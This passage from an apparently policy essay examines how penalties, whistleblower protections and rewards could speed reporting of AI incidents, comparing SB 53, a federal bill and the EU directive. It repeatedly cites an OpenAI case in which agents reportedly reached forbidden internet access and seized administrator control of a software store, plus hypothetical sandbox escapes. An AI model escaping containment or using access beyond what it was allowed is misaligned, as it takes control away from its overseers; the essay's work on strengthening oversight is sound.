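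Oddly, the model therefore implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. A government that cares more about a crime investigates it harder, so banks are already more likely to be caught and a smaller fine is enough to make them report. After a frightening AI incident, lawmakers are likely to both raise the penalties and pay for more inspections. In the model, that combination is the most likely to overwhelm the recipient with reports.

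American figures fit this account. In an earlier version of the article, Takáts (2006) reported that the US agency which collects these reports had fined institutions $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004 for failing to file them. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained that institutions seemed to think they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the activity reported was suspicious.

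The evidence is only suggestive. After the September 2001 attacks, investigators turned to terrorism, which could have reduced ordinary prosecutions whatever the banks did. Reports can also help investigators with other crimes without leading to a money-laundering charge.

In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections with reporting by banks that had not been inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is better evidence than the American totals because it has a comparison group. The study covers banks, not individual staff, but it suggests that more frequent inspections can produce useful reports, which bigger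 fines might bury among low-quality ones.

Takáts suggests smaller fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 8 would bring the cost of a report to 10 and restore the 5% threshold even with a penalty of 1,000. Charging AI staff would be a mistake, though, because a fee would stop people who are unsure what they have seen from reporting it. A better remedy is to let reporters say how worried they are. The flood of reports does so much damage in the model because banks cannot indicate their degree of suspicion. An engineer can write "probably nothing, but the agent reached a server I did not expect", and the safety team can rank that report below more urgent ones.

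### Penalties for staff and executives at AI developers

These cases support personal penalties that are heavier for more senior people and that depend on what people did with bad news, not on how much harm followed.

The duty of engineers and on-call staff should be to tell a named person about a few easily recognised events, such as an agent reaching a system outside its task. An internal report should be enough to meet this duty, as it is in British money-laundering law. If the company regularly audits its logs, the penalty for not reporting can be modest, and a disciplinary sanction would probably be enough. If missing a vague warning sign were a crime, nervous staff would send the safety team hundreds of reports. Prison for causing an escape would give the people who knew most about it a reason to withhold information.

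The penalty for reporting late should be lighter than the penalty for never reporting. If the OpenAI team that saw forbidden internet access in late May had said nothing until 27 June, its report would have been a month late but still two weeks ahead of the break-in. A rule that punished the team as heavily for reporting then as for never reporting would have weakened its incentive to report before the break-in. In the Gree case, the executives' legal position got worse with every month they waited, which may be one reason people in their position keep waiting.

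Executives can reasonably face more personal liability than other staff. A law could require a named executive to answer in writing, within a few days, any staff warning about monitoring or containment. It could fine or ban an executive who ignored such a warning, and forbid the company to pay the fine. OpenAI executives did reply to two employees, telling them that tests had to move forward quickly, so the law would also have to require each answer to give a decision and reasons that a regulator could later read. An executive who gave honest reasons and turned out to be wrong should not face a penalty, because executives would otherwise soon leave the answers to lawyers.

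Prison makes most sense for destroying evidence, lying to investigators or ordering someone else to keep quiet. These penalties give nobody a reason to file trivial reports, because reporting more does not help anyone avoid them, and they do not threaten an engineer who has made an honest mistake. If they applied before any investigation began, they would also close the gap left by the Sullivan case. Proof would be difficult, because people usually give an order to keep quiet in conversation, and the only witness may still work for the person who gave it.

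## Protecting reporters against retaliation

When a manager orders a subordinate to keep an incident quiet, the subordinate may be the only witness, and the manager can still damage the subordinate's career. Whistleblower laws are meant to make it safe for that witness to speak. They forbid retaliation, meaning dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming someone for reporting, and they let victims claim compensation or their old job back.

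The US has no general law protecting private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Congress has not yet passed one for AI, so staff at AI developers depend mainly on state law.

### What a whistleblower has to show

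A whistleblower has to pass several tests, and failing one can be enough to lose the case.

A law against retaliation protects only the people it covers. After Congress protected staff who report fraud at listed companies in 2002, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress had to amend the law in 2010. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) presents this history as a warning against protecting only "employees".

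Some laws protect only reports that somebody broke the law, while others also protect reports of serious danger. Under the narrower laws, an employee who reports that an AI agent escaped from a test may not be protected, because this can happen without anyone having broken the law.

Most whistleblower laws require only a reasonable belief, so they can still protect someone who turns out to be wrong. They also limit who may receive the report, usually covering reports to a manager or a regulator but not to a journalist.

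The next element is whether the employer acted because of the report. Under the better American laws, the employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report. The last two elements are what a successful claimant receives and whether an employee can waive these rights in an employment contract.

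The table applies these tests to two Californian laws, a federal bill and the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive. The AI Act extends the directive to cover breaches of the act itself.

| Element | California Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, directors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants |
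| Which concerns | Violation of any law or regulation | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violation of SB 53 | Violation of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breach of the AI Act, including one that is very likely to happen |
| How sure | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe |
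| Recipients | A manager, a colleague able to investigate, any government agency | A manager, a covered colleague able to investigate, the attorney general, a federal authority | A manager, a colleague able to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The company's channel, a national authority or the EU; the public in limited cases |
| Proof | Contributing factor, then the employer must justify itself | The same | The same | The law presumes retaliation and the employer must justify itself |
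| Remedies | Damages, reinstatement, a penalty of up to $10,000 | Court orders and legal costs; lawyers disagree about damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
| Contracts | No company rule may prevent a report | No contract or rule may prevent a report | Nobody can waive the rights, and the employer cannot force arbitration | Nobody can waive the rights |

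California's SB 53 protects only "covered" employees who report a catastrophic danger, but the state's Labor Code 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that the company has broken the law, including SB 53's other requirements. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, such violations include a missed incident report, a misleading statement about safety and a failure to follow the company's own published framework.

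### Federal protection is still only a bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It is S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, so he could not schedule it himself. In a letter, 22 groups urged that committee's chairman to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

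Grassley has since tried two ways to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They praise the amendment for covering contractors, though the original bill also covers them.

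In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips committee and debate but fails if one senator objects. The request did not succeed. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul had objected to a similar request and blocked a bill requiring an emergency off switch for advanced AI, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

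The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain and politically complicated. Anything that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the Senate bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so somebody will probably reintroduce that bill. The Great American AI Act, the House draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, also has whistleblower provisions.

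### An engineer, an evaluator and a manager

Suppose an agent tries to get out of its sandbox and fails. The on-call engineer thinks the next attempt could succeed, but a manager tells the engineer to forget about it. An outside evaluator testing the same model and a second manager, whose job is to report such events, also see the attempt. The engineer, the evaluator and the second manager might each lose work for speaking up.

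| Person | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Only if the company has also broken a law | Probably not | Probably | Only if the event points to a breach of the AI Act |
| Outside evaluator | Against the evaluator's own employer at most | No | Against the evaluator's own employer, but not the developer | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act |
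| Manager whose job is to report | Yes, for violations | Yes, for violations and catastrophic dangers | Probably | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act |

On-call staff in California probably count as covered employees under SB 53, but few of them could reasonably believe that one failed escape posed a danger large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, read literally, excludes a risk of 49 deaths.

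The engineer may have a better claim to protection under the company's own framework. If a large developer has promised to investigate every escape attempt and then ignores one, it may have broken SB 53, and any employee can report that. But if a developer promises less, its staff have fewer violations to report. Before the law passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that tying protection to breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

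New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. An engineer working in either state would therefore have a stronger case than one in San Francisco.

The federal bill uses the same phrase but also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this condition, because no other federal whistleblower law has it and an employer could cite any token response in its defence. In the example, the manager's order to forget the event would help the engineer show that the company failed to respond appropriately. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June alert before advising that the test could go on, so a colleague who disagreed with them would have found that harder to show.

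The bill also protects an engineer who reports any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. The engineer does not have to show a minimum level of harm or a poor response. A flaw that lets an agent escape a research network might also let a thief take the model. When OpenAI's responders found in July that agents had taken administrator control of the software store, they could plausibly have reported it under this provision.

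Protections based on employment leave gaps for outside evaluators, because they don't work for the developer. SB 53 does not cover them. The federal bill would prohibit an evaluation organisation from dismissing its own researcher for reporting, but if the developer responded by cutting off the organisation's access to its models, the researcher would have no claim against the developer under the bill. Gitau and colleagues would protect everyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and they cite as a precedent a law that protects the staff of federal contractors.

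This gap is becoming more important. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California has set up systems to certify AI evaluators and register AI auditors, and that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. The EU directive already deals with the problem, because it counts cancelling a contract as retaliation and protects the organisation the whistleblower works for.

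Reporting is part of the manager's job, and in some older US employment cases courts refused to protect managers who had only done their duty by passing on a complaint. California law protects employees whether or not disclosure is part of their job, and SB 53's protections are aimed specifically at people with this manager's responsibilities. The federal bill doesn't address whether employees are protected when reporting is part of their job.

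A company might also order a manager not to file a report that the law requires. A timely incident report does not reveal a violation, because none has happened yet. California's section 1102.5 covers this case too, because it protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. The federal bill has no such clause, and Gitau and colleagues propose adding one.

### Why SB 53 protects so few people

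Earlier versions of SB 53 protected every employee, contractor, board member and corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press compared the texts and found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, limited protection to employees in safety roles. An expert panel appointed by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, could not recall the details of the changes when asked, and his office would not say who had requested the amendments.

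The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways and found it the weakest on every measure. All three federal laws protect contractors and allow reports of hazards that break no law. The comparison is fair, but the article overstates SB 53's limits when it says the law protects reports only after harm has occurred, except when an employee accurately predicts one catastrophic scenario. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists, and any employee can report a violation of SB 53 before anyone is hurt. The critics are right, though, that SB 53 does not protect reports of an ordinary near miss.

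Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said that if too many people qualify for the protection, more of them will use it unfairly against companies, and that the drafters took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* is more sceptical, arguing that California already had significant protections and that the new ones have serious side effects.

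The trade secrets argument is strongest against a law that protects public disclosure. A competitor could hire an engineer who knows how a model works and call the leak whistleblowing. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability might also help someone copy it. The Institute for Law & AI accepts both points, but they are much weaker against a law that protects only confidential reports to a government agency.

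Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) reply in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets. They add that an employee can often report a finding, such as a failed safety test, without explaining how the model works. An engineer could keep an agent's weights secret while reporting that it had reached the internet.

The regulator will sometimes need technical details that are trade secrets, and neither existing law nor the federal AI bill clearly protects staff who disclose them to report a danger that breaks no law. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people give trade secrets to the government or a lawyer in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The AI bill would protect reports of dangers that break no law, provided the act of reporting is itself "lawful". A developer could argue that disclosing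 a trade secret in such a report is unlawful. Extending the 2016 immunity to these reports would remove the doubt with little harm to companies, because the secret would still go only to officials.

Mistaken reports take up investigators' time and may harm innocent managers, but an early warning system has to accept some of them, because protecting only correct reports would favour engineers who wait for proof. Malicious reports need a different response, and the EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly make false ones. Excluding contractors and junior staff from protection does not help separate honest reports from dishonest ones.

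### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who describe the dispute, point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

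The public facts do not show which account is right. A claim like this could fail because section 1102.5 would require her to have reasonably believed that the launch broke a law, and a concern about child safety, though serious, has little to do with catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. If she met the section 1102.5 requirement, the short interval before her dismissal would help her show that her objections contributed to it. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

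The company would hold most of the evidence on that last question, such as the complaint against her, the investigators' notes and records of how it had treated other people accused of the same thing. Motives can also be mixed. A company might receive a genuine complaint about a critic and pursue it harder than it would a complaint about anyone else. The contributing-factor test exists for such cases, and under it the employee does not have to prove that the official reason was invented.

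Gitau and colleagues propose that the law should presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the employee's report. California already does this for some claims. The employee would not have to prove a motive at the start, but the presumption would not decide a dispute like OpenAI's, where the employer offers a separate reason. An employer could also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

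Less open retaliation is harder to prove than dismissal, which leaves a record. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, rather than dismissal. A researcher might get less computing power, a duller project or a lukewarm review. The federal bill forbids discrimination "in any other manner", which is broad enough to cover such treatment, but a jury would have to find that a change of project was a punishment.

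Even a strong retaliation case can take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a complaint under the aviation whistleblower law, and the Labor Department investigated it for nearly four years. His deposition began three years after that, and he died by suicide before it was finished. The AI bill would let a whistleblower go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. It would allow up to six years to sue, but the initial complaint would follow the aviation law's procedures, so that law's 90-day deadline seems to apply. An engineer who had read only about the six-year limit could miss the earlier deadline.

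The 180-day wait is also too long for an engineer on an H-1B visa, whose 60 days to find a new sponsor could run out four months before they could sue. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover threats to a person's immigration status. This would help against a manager who uses the visa to keep someone quiet, but it would not stop the 60 days from running out.

Compensation may also fall short of the reporter's losses. Suppose an engineer who earns $300,000 a year in salary spends six months out of work and loses $900,000 in unvested shares. Double back pay would be $300,000, but the total loss would be $1.05 million. The engineer could claim the shares as damages, but courts have not settled whether unvested shares count, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name them.

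California's maximum penalty for retaliation is $10,000, which is trivial for the employer at 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine of 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be at least $5 million for such a company. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers who authorise it. Federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal crime, but it does not cover retaliation for warning about a danger that breaks no law.

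Contracts can keep people quiet even when a court would refuse to enforce them. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, and few people would do the same. Another employee, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, knew of no government channel and believed that using one would breach the company's confidentiality agreement. The federal bill would make such a clause unenforceable against a protected report, but employees who don't know that may still stay quiet. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule goes further by forbidding companies to impede reports to the commission. Gitau and colleagues would copy that rule, so that a company could break the law just by writing the clause.

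### Where a whistleblower can send a report

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has asked people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal. A law firm article published by Mondaq lists laws she could use in response, including the state's data security law, federal hacking law and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act. Her office can investigate and sue, so a report could quickly have consequences. But an engineer who helped cause the incident would be admitting their role to a prosecutor, and the announcement doesn't promise immunity.

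California's attorney general must run a whistleblower hotline, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The hotline was not designed for AI, and its staff forward calls to whichever agency seems appropriate. A covered employee's report under SB 53 is exempt from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature. The Institute for Law & AI still criticises the state's external reporting channels for not guaranteeing anonymity, and doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

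Under SB 53, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while employees send warnings about catastrophic risks to the attorney general. Unless the two offices share what they receive, neither will see that an employee has described an incident the company never reported.

The EU's AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. Reporters can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted mailbox. This two-way contact suits early reports better than a one-way form, because the first message about an incident is usually incomplete. The office also directly oversees the makers of general-purpose models and can ask them for documents.

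The directive began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act only on 2 August 2026, so people who used the channel in its first eight months might have had no protection. A bigger problem is that most frontier models come from California, and a Californian engineer can write to Brussels but would struggle to use a European country's employment law against an American employer. Section 1102.5 might not help either, since it protects reports to government agencies about violations of US federal, state or local rules. A developer's staff in Paris or Dublin would be much safer reporting the same event, provided the AI Act covers the model.

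### What these laws do for speed

None of these laws gives whistleblowers more for reporting sooner, but they can still affect timing, as the earlier example of an engineer with a waiver for prompt reports shows. That engineer faced a loss of 30 in standing from reporting at once and an expected loss of 32 from waiting. Suppose protection against retaliation cuts the loss of standing from 30 to 20. The loss from reporting at once is then 20 and the expected loss from waiting is 28, so the advantage of reporting early grows from 2 to 8. Early reporters benefit more because they are certain to need the protection, while someone who waits has only a 40% chance of needing it.

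That effect depends on the law protecting the engineer from the first day, and SB 53 often doesn't. An employee can safely tell the state that the company failed to report an incident only after the company's deadline has passed. If the OpenAI alert of 27 June had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have made an employee wait until the break-in was under way, while a 72-hour deadline would have made them wait only until 1 July. A shorter deadline therefore also lets staff go outside the company sooner.

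The catastrophic threshold causes a similar delay, because an engineer becomes more confident of meeting it as the situation gets worse. The federal bill's condition about an inadequate response also causes delay, since the engineer may have to wait to see what the company does. But the bill's provision on security lapses would protect a report made on the day someone found the lapse.

SB 53 gives covered employees an anonymous internal channel, which they can use in good faith without meeting the stricter test of reasonable cause. That should encourage people who are unsure to report. But protection against retaliation still depends on reasonable cause, so an engineer who reports an honest hunch may have no claim if the company works out who wrote the message. The company could often do so, because so few people know about any one incident.

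Large developers must send monthly updates to the person who used that channel and quarterly updates to their own board. An engineer who reported on 27 June might have heard nothing until 27 July, two weeks after the break-in. The EU directive allows seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to give feedback. Whistleblowers who go public generally keep their protection only if the authority has failed to act in that time, unless there is an imminent danger to the public.

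A legislature could protect every good-faith internal report about an escape or attempted escape, whatever its size. To reward speed without paying anyone, it could extend the presumption of retaliation from 90 days to a year for people who report within 24 hours of first seeing the event. If only these prompt reporters had the lower loss of standing in the example, the loss from waiting would again be 32, and the advantage of reporting at once would be 12 instead of 8. People who report later should keep the ordinary protection, because an engineer who has hesitated for a week may still be the first to report the event.

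## Rewarding early reports: payments to people and leniency for companies

Legal protection can only reduce what people lose by reporting. Several US agencies also pay for information, and some offer lighter penalties to companies that report themselves. Either offer can lead to earlier reports, but some existing rules give people a financial reason to wait.

### How the SEC pays for tips

The SEC, the US securities regulator, runs the best-known programme. A whistleblower whose tip leads to a case with sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10–30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the year to September 2026, the agency received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. Awards are usually for tips from earlier years, so the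 numbers of tips and recipients do not match up exactly, but most people who send a tip will never receive anything.

The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower unreasonably delayed reporting, and did so eight times in the 2025 fiscal year. It can also reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, or increase it if they used the company's internal channel. If the maximum award would be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC normally pays the full 30%.

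Companies feared that this money would lead staff to bypass them. The SEC (2011) considered the effect on internal compliance but did not propose making people report internally first. Its rule instead lets an employee who tells the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally use the date of the internal report. The law firm Weil (2011) described this as keeping the whistleblower's "place in line". An engineer who tells a manager on 1 March and the SEC on 20 June therefore ranks ahead of a colleague who goes straight to the SEC on 2 March. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), an employee who tells the SEC within the 120 days can still claim an award if the company passes on the information itself.

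Compliance and internal audit staff usually cannot claim an award, because finding misconduct is their job. Littler's *Fleet-Footed Investigations and Prompt Remedial Action* explains one exception, which applies when other responsible people at the company have had the information for more than 120 days without dealing with it properly. JD Supra's *SEC Awards $300,000 to an Audit & Compliance Professional for Whistleblowing* describes the first such award, to someone who reported internally and then went to the SEC after 120 days of apparent inaction. The exception makes sense for accounting fraud that has run for years. But security staff who respond to alerts at an AI developer have a similar job, and a law that made them wait four months to become eligible would not help stop an escaped agent.

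### Does money draw reports away from the company?

Payments seem to encourage people to report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act pays people who reveal fraud against the government, and 14% in other industries. The researchers found no evidence that the payments led to more frivolous lawsuits. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the comparison cannot show how many employees told a manager first.

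Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of rewards by comparing whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act in courts whose rulings made the rewards more or less attractive. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement or won the Justice Department's support, so the additional lawsuits were not mainly meritless.

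Neither study measured what happened to companies' own hotlines. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined nearly two million internal hotline reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. This suggests that a company would lose something valuable if payments led staff to stop using its hotline, though companies that receive more reports may also be better run in other ways.

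There is little sign that insiders are abandoning internal reporting in large numbers. Several of the SEC's earlier annual reports found that roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had raised their concerns internally first. These figures are not conclusive, because they exclude insiders who did not win awards and the SEC's rules favour those who report internally.

A 2018 court ruling probably changed the incentive more than the payments had. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the payments, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Somers could have used an older law, but Dodd-Frank offers double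 rather than ordinary back pay and gives employees years to complain rather than 180 days.

Dodd-Frank now protects an employee who reports internally only if the employee also told the SEC before the employer retaliated, according to National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post-Digital Realty*. The 120-day rule lets an employee who has reported internally wait to tell the SEC without losing the award money, but an employee dismissed on the second day, before telling the SEC, doesn't get Dodd-Frank's stronger protection against retaliation. The safest course is to tell the company and the SEC on the same day. Business Law Today's *It's All in the Footnotes* concluded that the Digital Realty ruling and the record awards together gave whistleblowers a clear incentive to go to the SEC.

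The SEC's *2018 Annual Report* noted a rise in tips in the months after the ruling. Tips rose from about 4,500 in fiscal year 2017 to more than 5,200 in 2018, but they had been rising for years and barely changed in 2019. Nobody seems to have counted the internal reports that the ruling prevented. An AI law can avoid the problem by protecting internal reports from the start, as the federal AI whistleblower bill would.

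### Thirty whistleblowers

Most research on rewards concerns fraud. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a wider range of cases to work out how an AI whistleblower programme should attract reports. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

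Beri and Baker gave a range where the sources left a fact unclear. Their figure of 57–67% for retaliation means that 17 of the 30 people suffered it and three more may have.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | At least 43% |
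| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | At least 40% |
| Reported internally first | 50% |
| Made the last report to an outsider | At least 83% |
| First reported within a year of discovery | At least 67% |

The 27% with a financial motive probably understates how much rewards could encourage reporting, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Many of those who first reported inside the organisation later reported outside it, which suggests impatience more than a financial motive. The timing is less encouraging for AI, because a report within a year counts as fairly quick in this sample, while the OpenAI affair went from first sighting to public disclosure in eight weeks.

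Beri and Baker propose a single whistleblower office for the whole AI industry. It would pay whistleblowers a share of the sanctions, perhaps more than the SEC's 10–30%, because staff at AI developers may give up lucrative careers by reporting. The share would have to stay below 100%, or a company and an employee could break the law together and split the profit. The office would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and offer witness protection to people facing threats of violence. (Four of the 30 received death threats.) It would need enough staff, since critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year.

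The proposed advice service may be the most useful part for early reporting. It would tell people whether they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the rules. An engineer who is unsure about a strange log entry could ask that day instead of waiting for proof.

The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who reported successfully, so it cannot show how they differ from colleagues who stayed silent. It also favours famous cases. This may inflate the retaliation figure, because dramatic retaliation attracts journalists, and may explain why only 13% sought anonymity, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. Even if the lists were representative, a sample of 30 would be consistent with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

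Rewards may also weaken the moral motive so common in these cases. The experiments that Beri and Baker cite generally find that rewards increase reporting, but conflict on whether they weaken this motive. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) put hypothetical cases to more than 2,000 employees and found that a small reward could work worse than none for people who already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong.

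### Why a share of the fine suits AI badly

Under the SEC's threshold, a whistleblower who reported a single violation of SB 53 would receive nothing, because the fine cannot exceed $1 million. Without the threshold, the maximum fine would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000. The engineer in the earlier example lost $1.05 million in pay and unvested shares. A 30% share would cover that loss only if the fine reached $3.5 million and the engineer were certain to receive the award.

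Larger daily fines would create a different problem by rewarding staff for delay. If Congress offered staff who report 10–30% of the FRONTIER Act's daily fines of up to $1 million, each day an engineer waited to reveal that the company had not reported an incident could add $100,000 to $300,000 to the award. Reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as the SEC does, would help, but awards should not grow with each day of delay in the first place.

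An award set as a share of the fine can also pay nothing for the best reports, because if an engineer reports a near miss and the developer fixes the flaw, there may be no violation and no fine. The award also depends on how actively the regulator enforces the rules. The SEC brought 56% fewer enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year than in 2023, according to the National Law Review, and a whistleblower cannot know which cases a future administration will pursue.

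A fixed payment avoids most of these problems. On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it would pay $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges for certain kinds of fraud, without waiting for the case to end. It wants to encourage prompt reports by letting people know roughly how much they might receive and when. According to the department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), the case need not produce a large fine, and whistleblowers can still qualify for a bigger award later. Anyone who actively took part in the fraud is ineligible.

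The programme covers health care and government benefits, so it would pay nothing for a report about an AI agent. Its top award is less than 3% of the engineer's loss in the example. An AI version could pay several hundred thousand dollars once a regulator had confirmed a serious incident, whether or not a fine followed. It could pay the most for reports made within 24 hours of the first sighting. A levy on large developers could fund it. The rule should exclude people who cause an incident deliberately, since otherwise an engineer could arrange an escape and collect the reward. People who report their own honest mistakes should still be eligible, because they may be the only ones who know about them.

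### Why a company might prefer not to look

Payments to staff do not change what the company loses by finding its own breaches. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the law professor Jennifer Arlen showed that heavier fines can discourage a company from looking for misconduct. Monitoring prevents some misconduct but also produces evidence of the rest. If the second effect is larger, monitoring increases the company's expected fines.

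Suppose a developer's agents escape ten times a year and the authorities find out about one escape in ten. If the fine is 100 for each escape they discover, the developer expects to pay 100 a year. Monitoring costs 20 a year and lets staff fix enough holes to cut escapes to six. But the logs and witnesses it creates raise the chance of discovery to 30%. The expected fine is then 6 × 0.3 × 100 = 180, so monitoring raises the developer's total expected cost from 100 to 200.

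As a remedy, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that the law keep the basic penalty high but reduce it substantially for companies that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate. The table shows how this changes the developer's yearly cost, assuming that monitoring finds all six escapes.

| Fine for each escape | No monitoring | Monitor and keep quiet | Monitor and report | Cheapest choice |
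|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, with no discount | 100 | 200 | 620 | No monitoring |
| 300, with no discount | 300 | 560 | 1,820 | No monitoring |
| 100, or 10 if the company reports it | 100 | 200 | 80 | Monitor and report |
| 300, or 40 if the company reports it | 300 | 560 | 260 | Monitor and report |

Tripling the fine without a discount widens the gap between not monitoring and monitoring without reporting from 100 to 260. With a discount, the higher fine is useful because the authorities can raise a reporting company's charge from 10 to 40 and still keep reporting its cheapest choice. The company also still has a reason to prevent escapes, since it must pay for each one it reports.

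OpenAI's position in California resembles those in the first two rows, because the state's complaint relies on the company's own count of its losses of control. A developer that had never counted them would have given the state less evidence.

### Cartels and polluters

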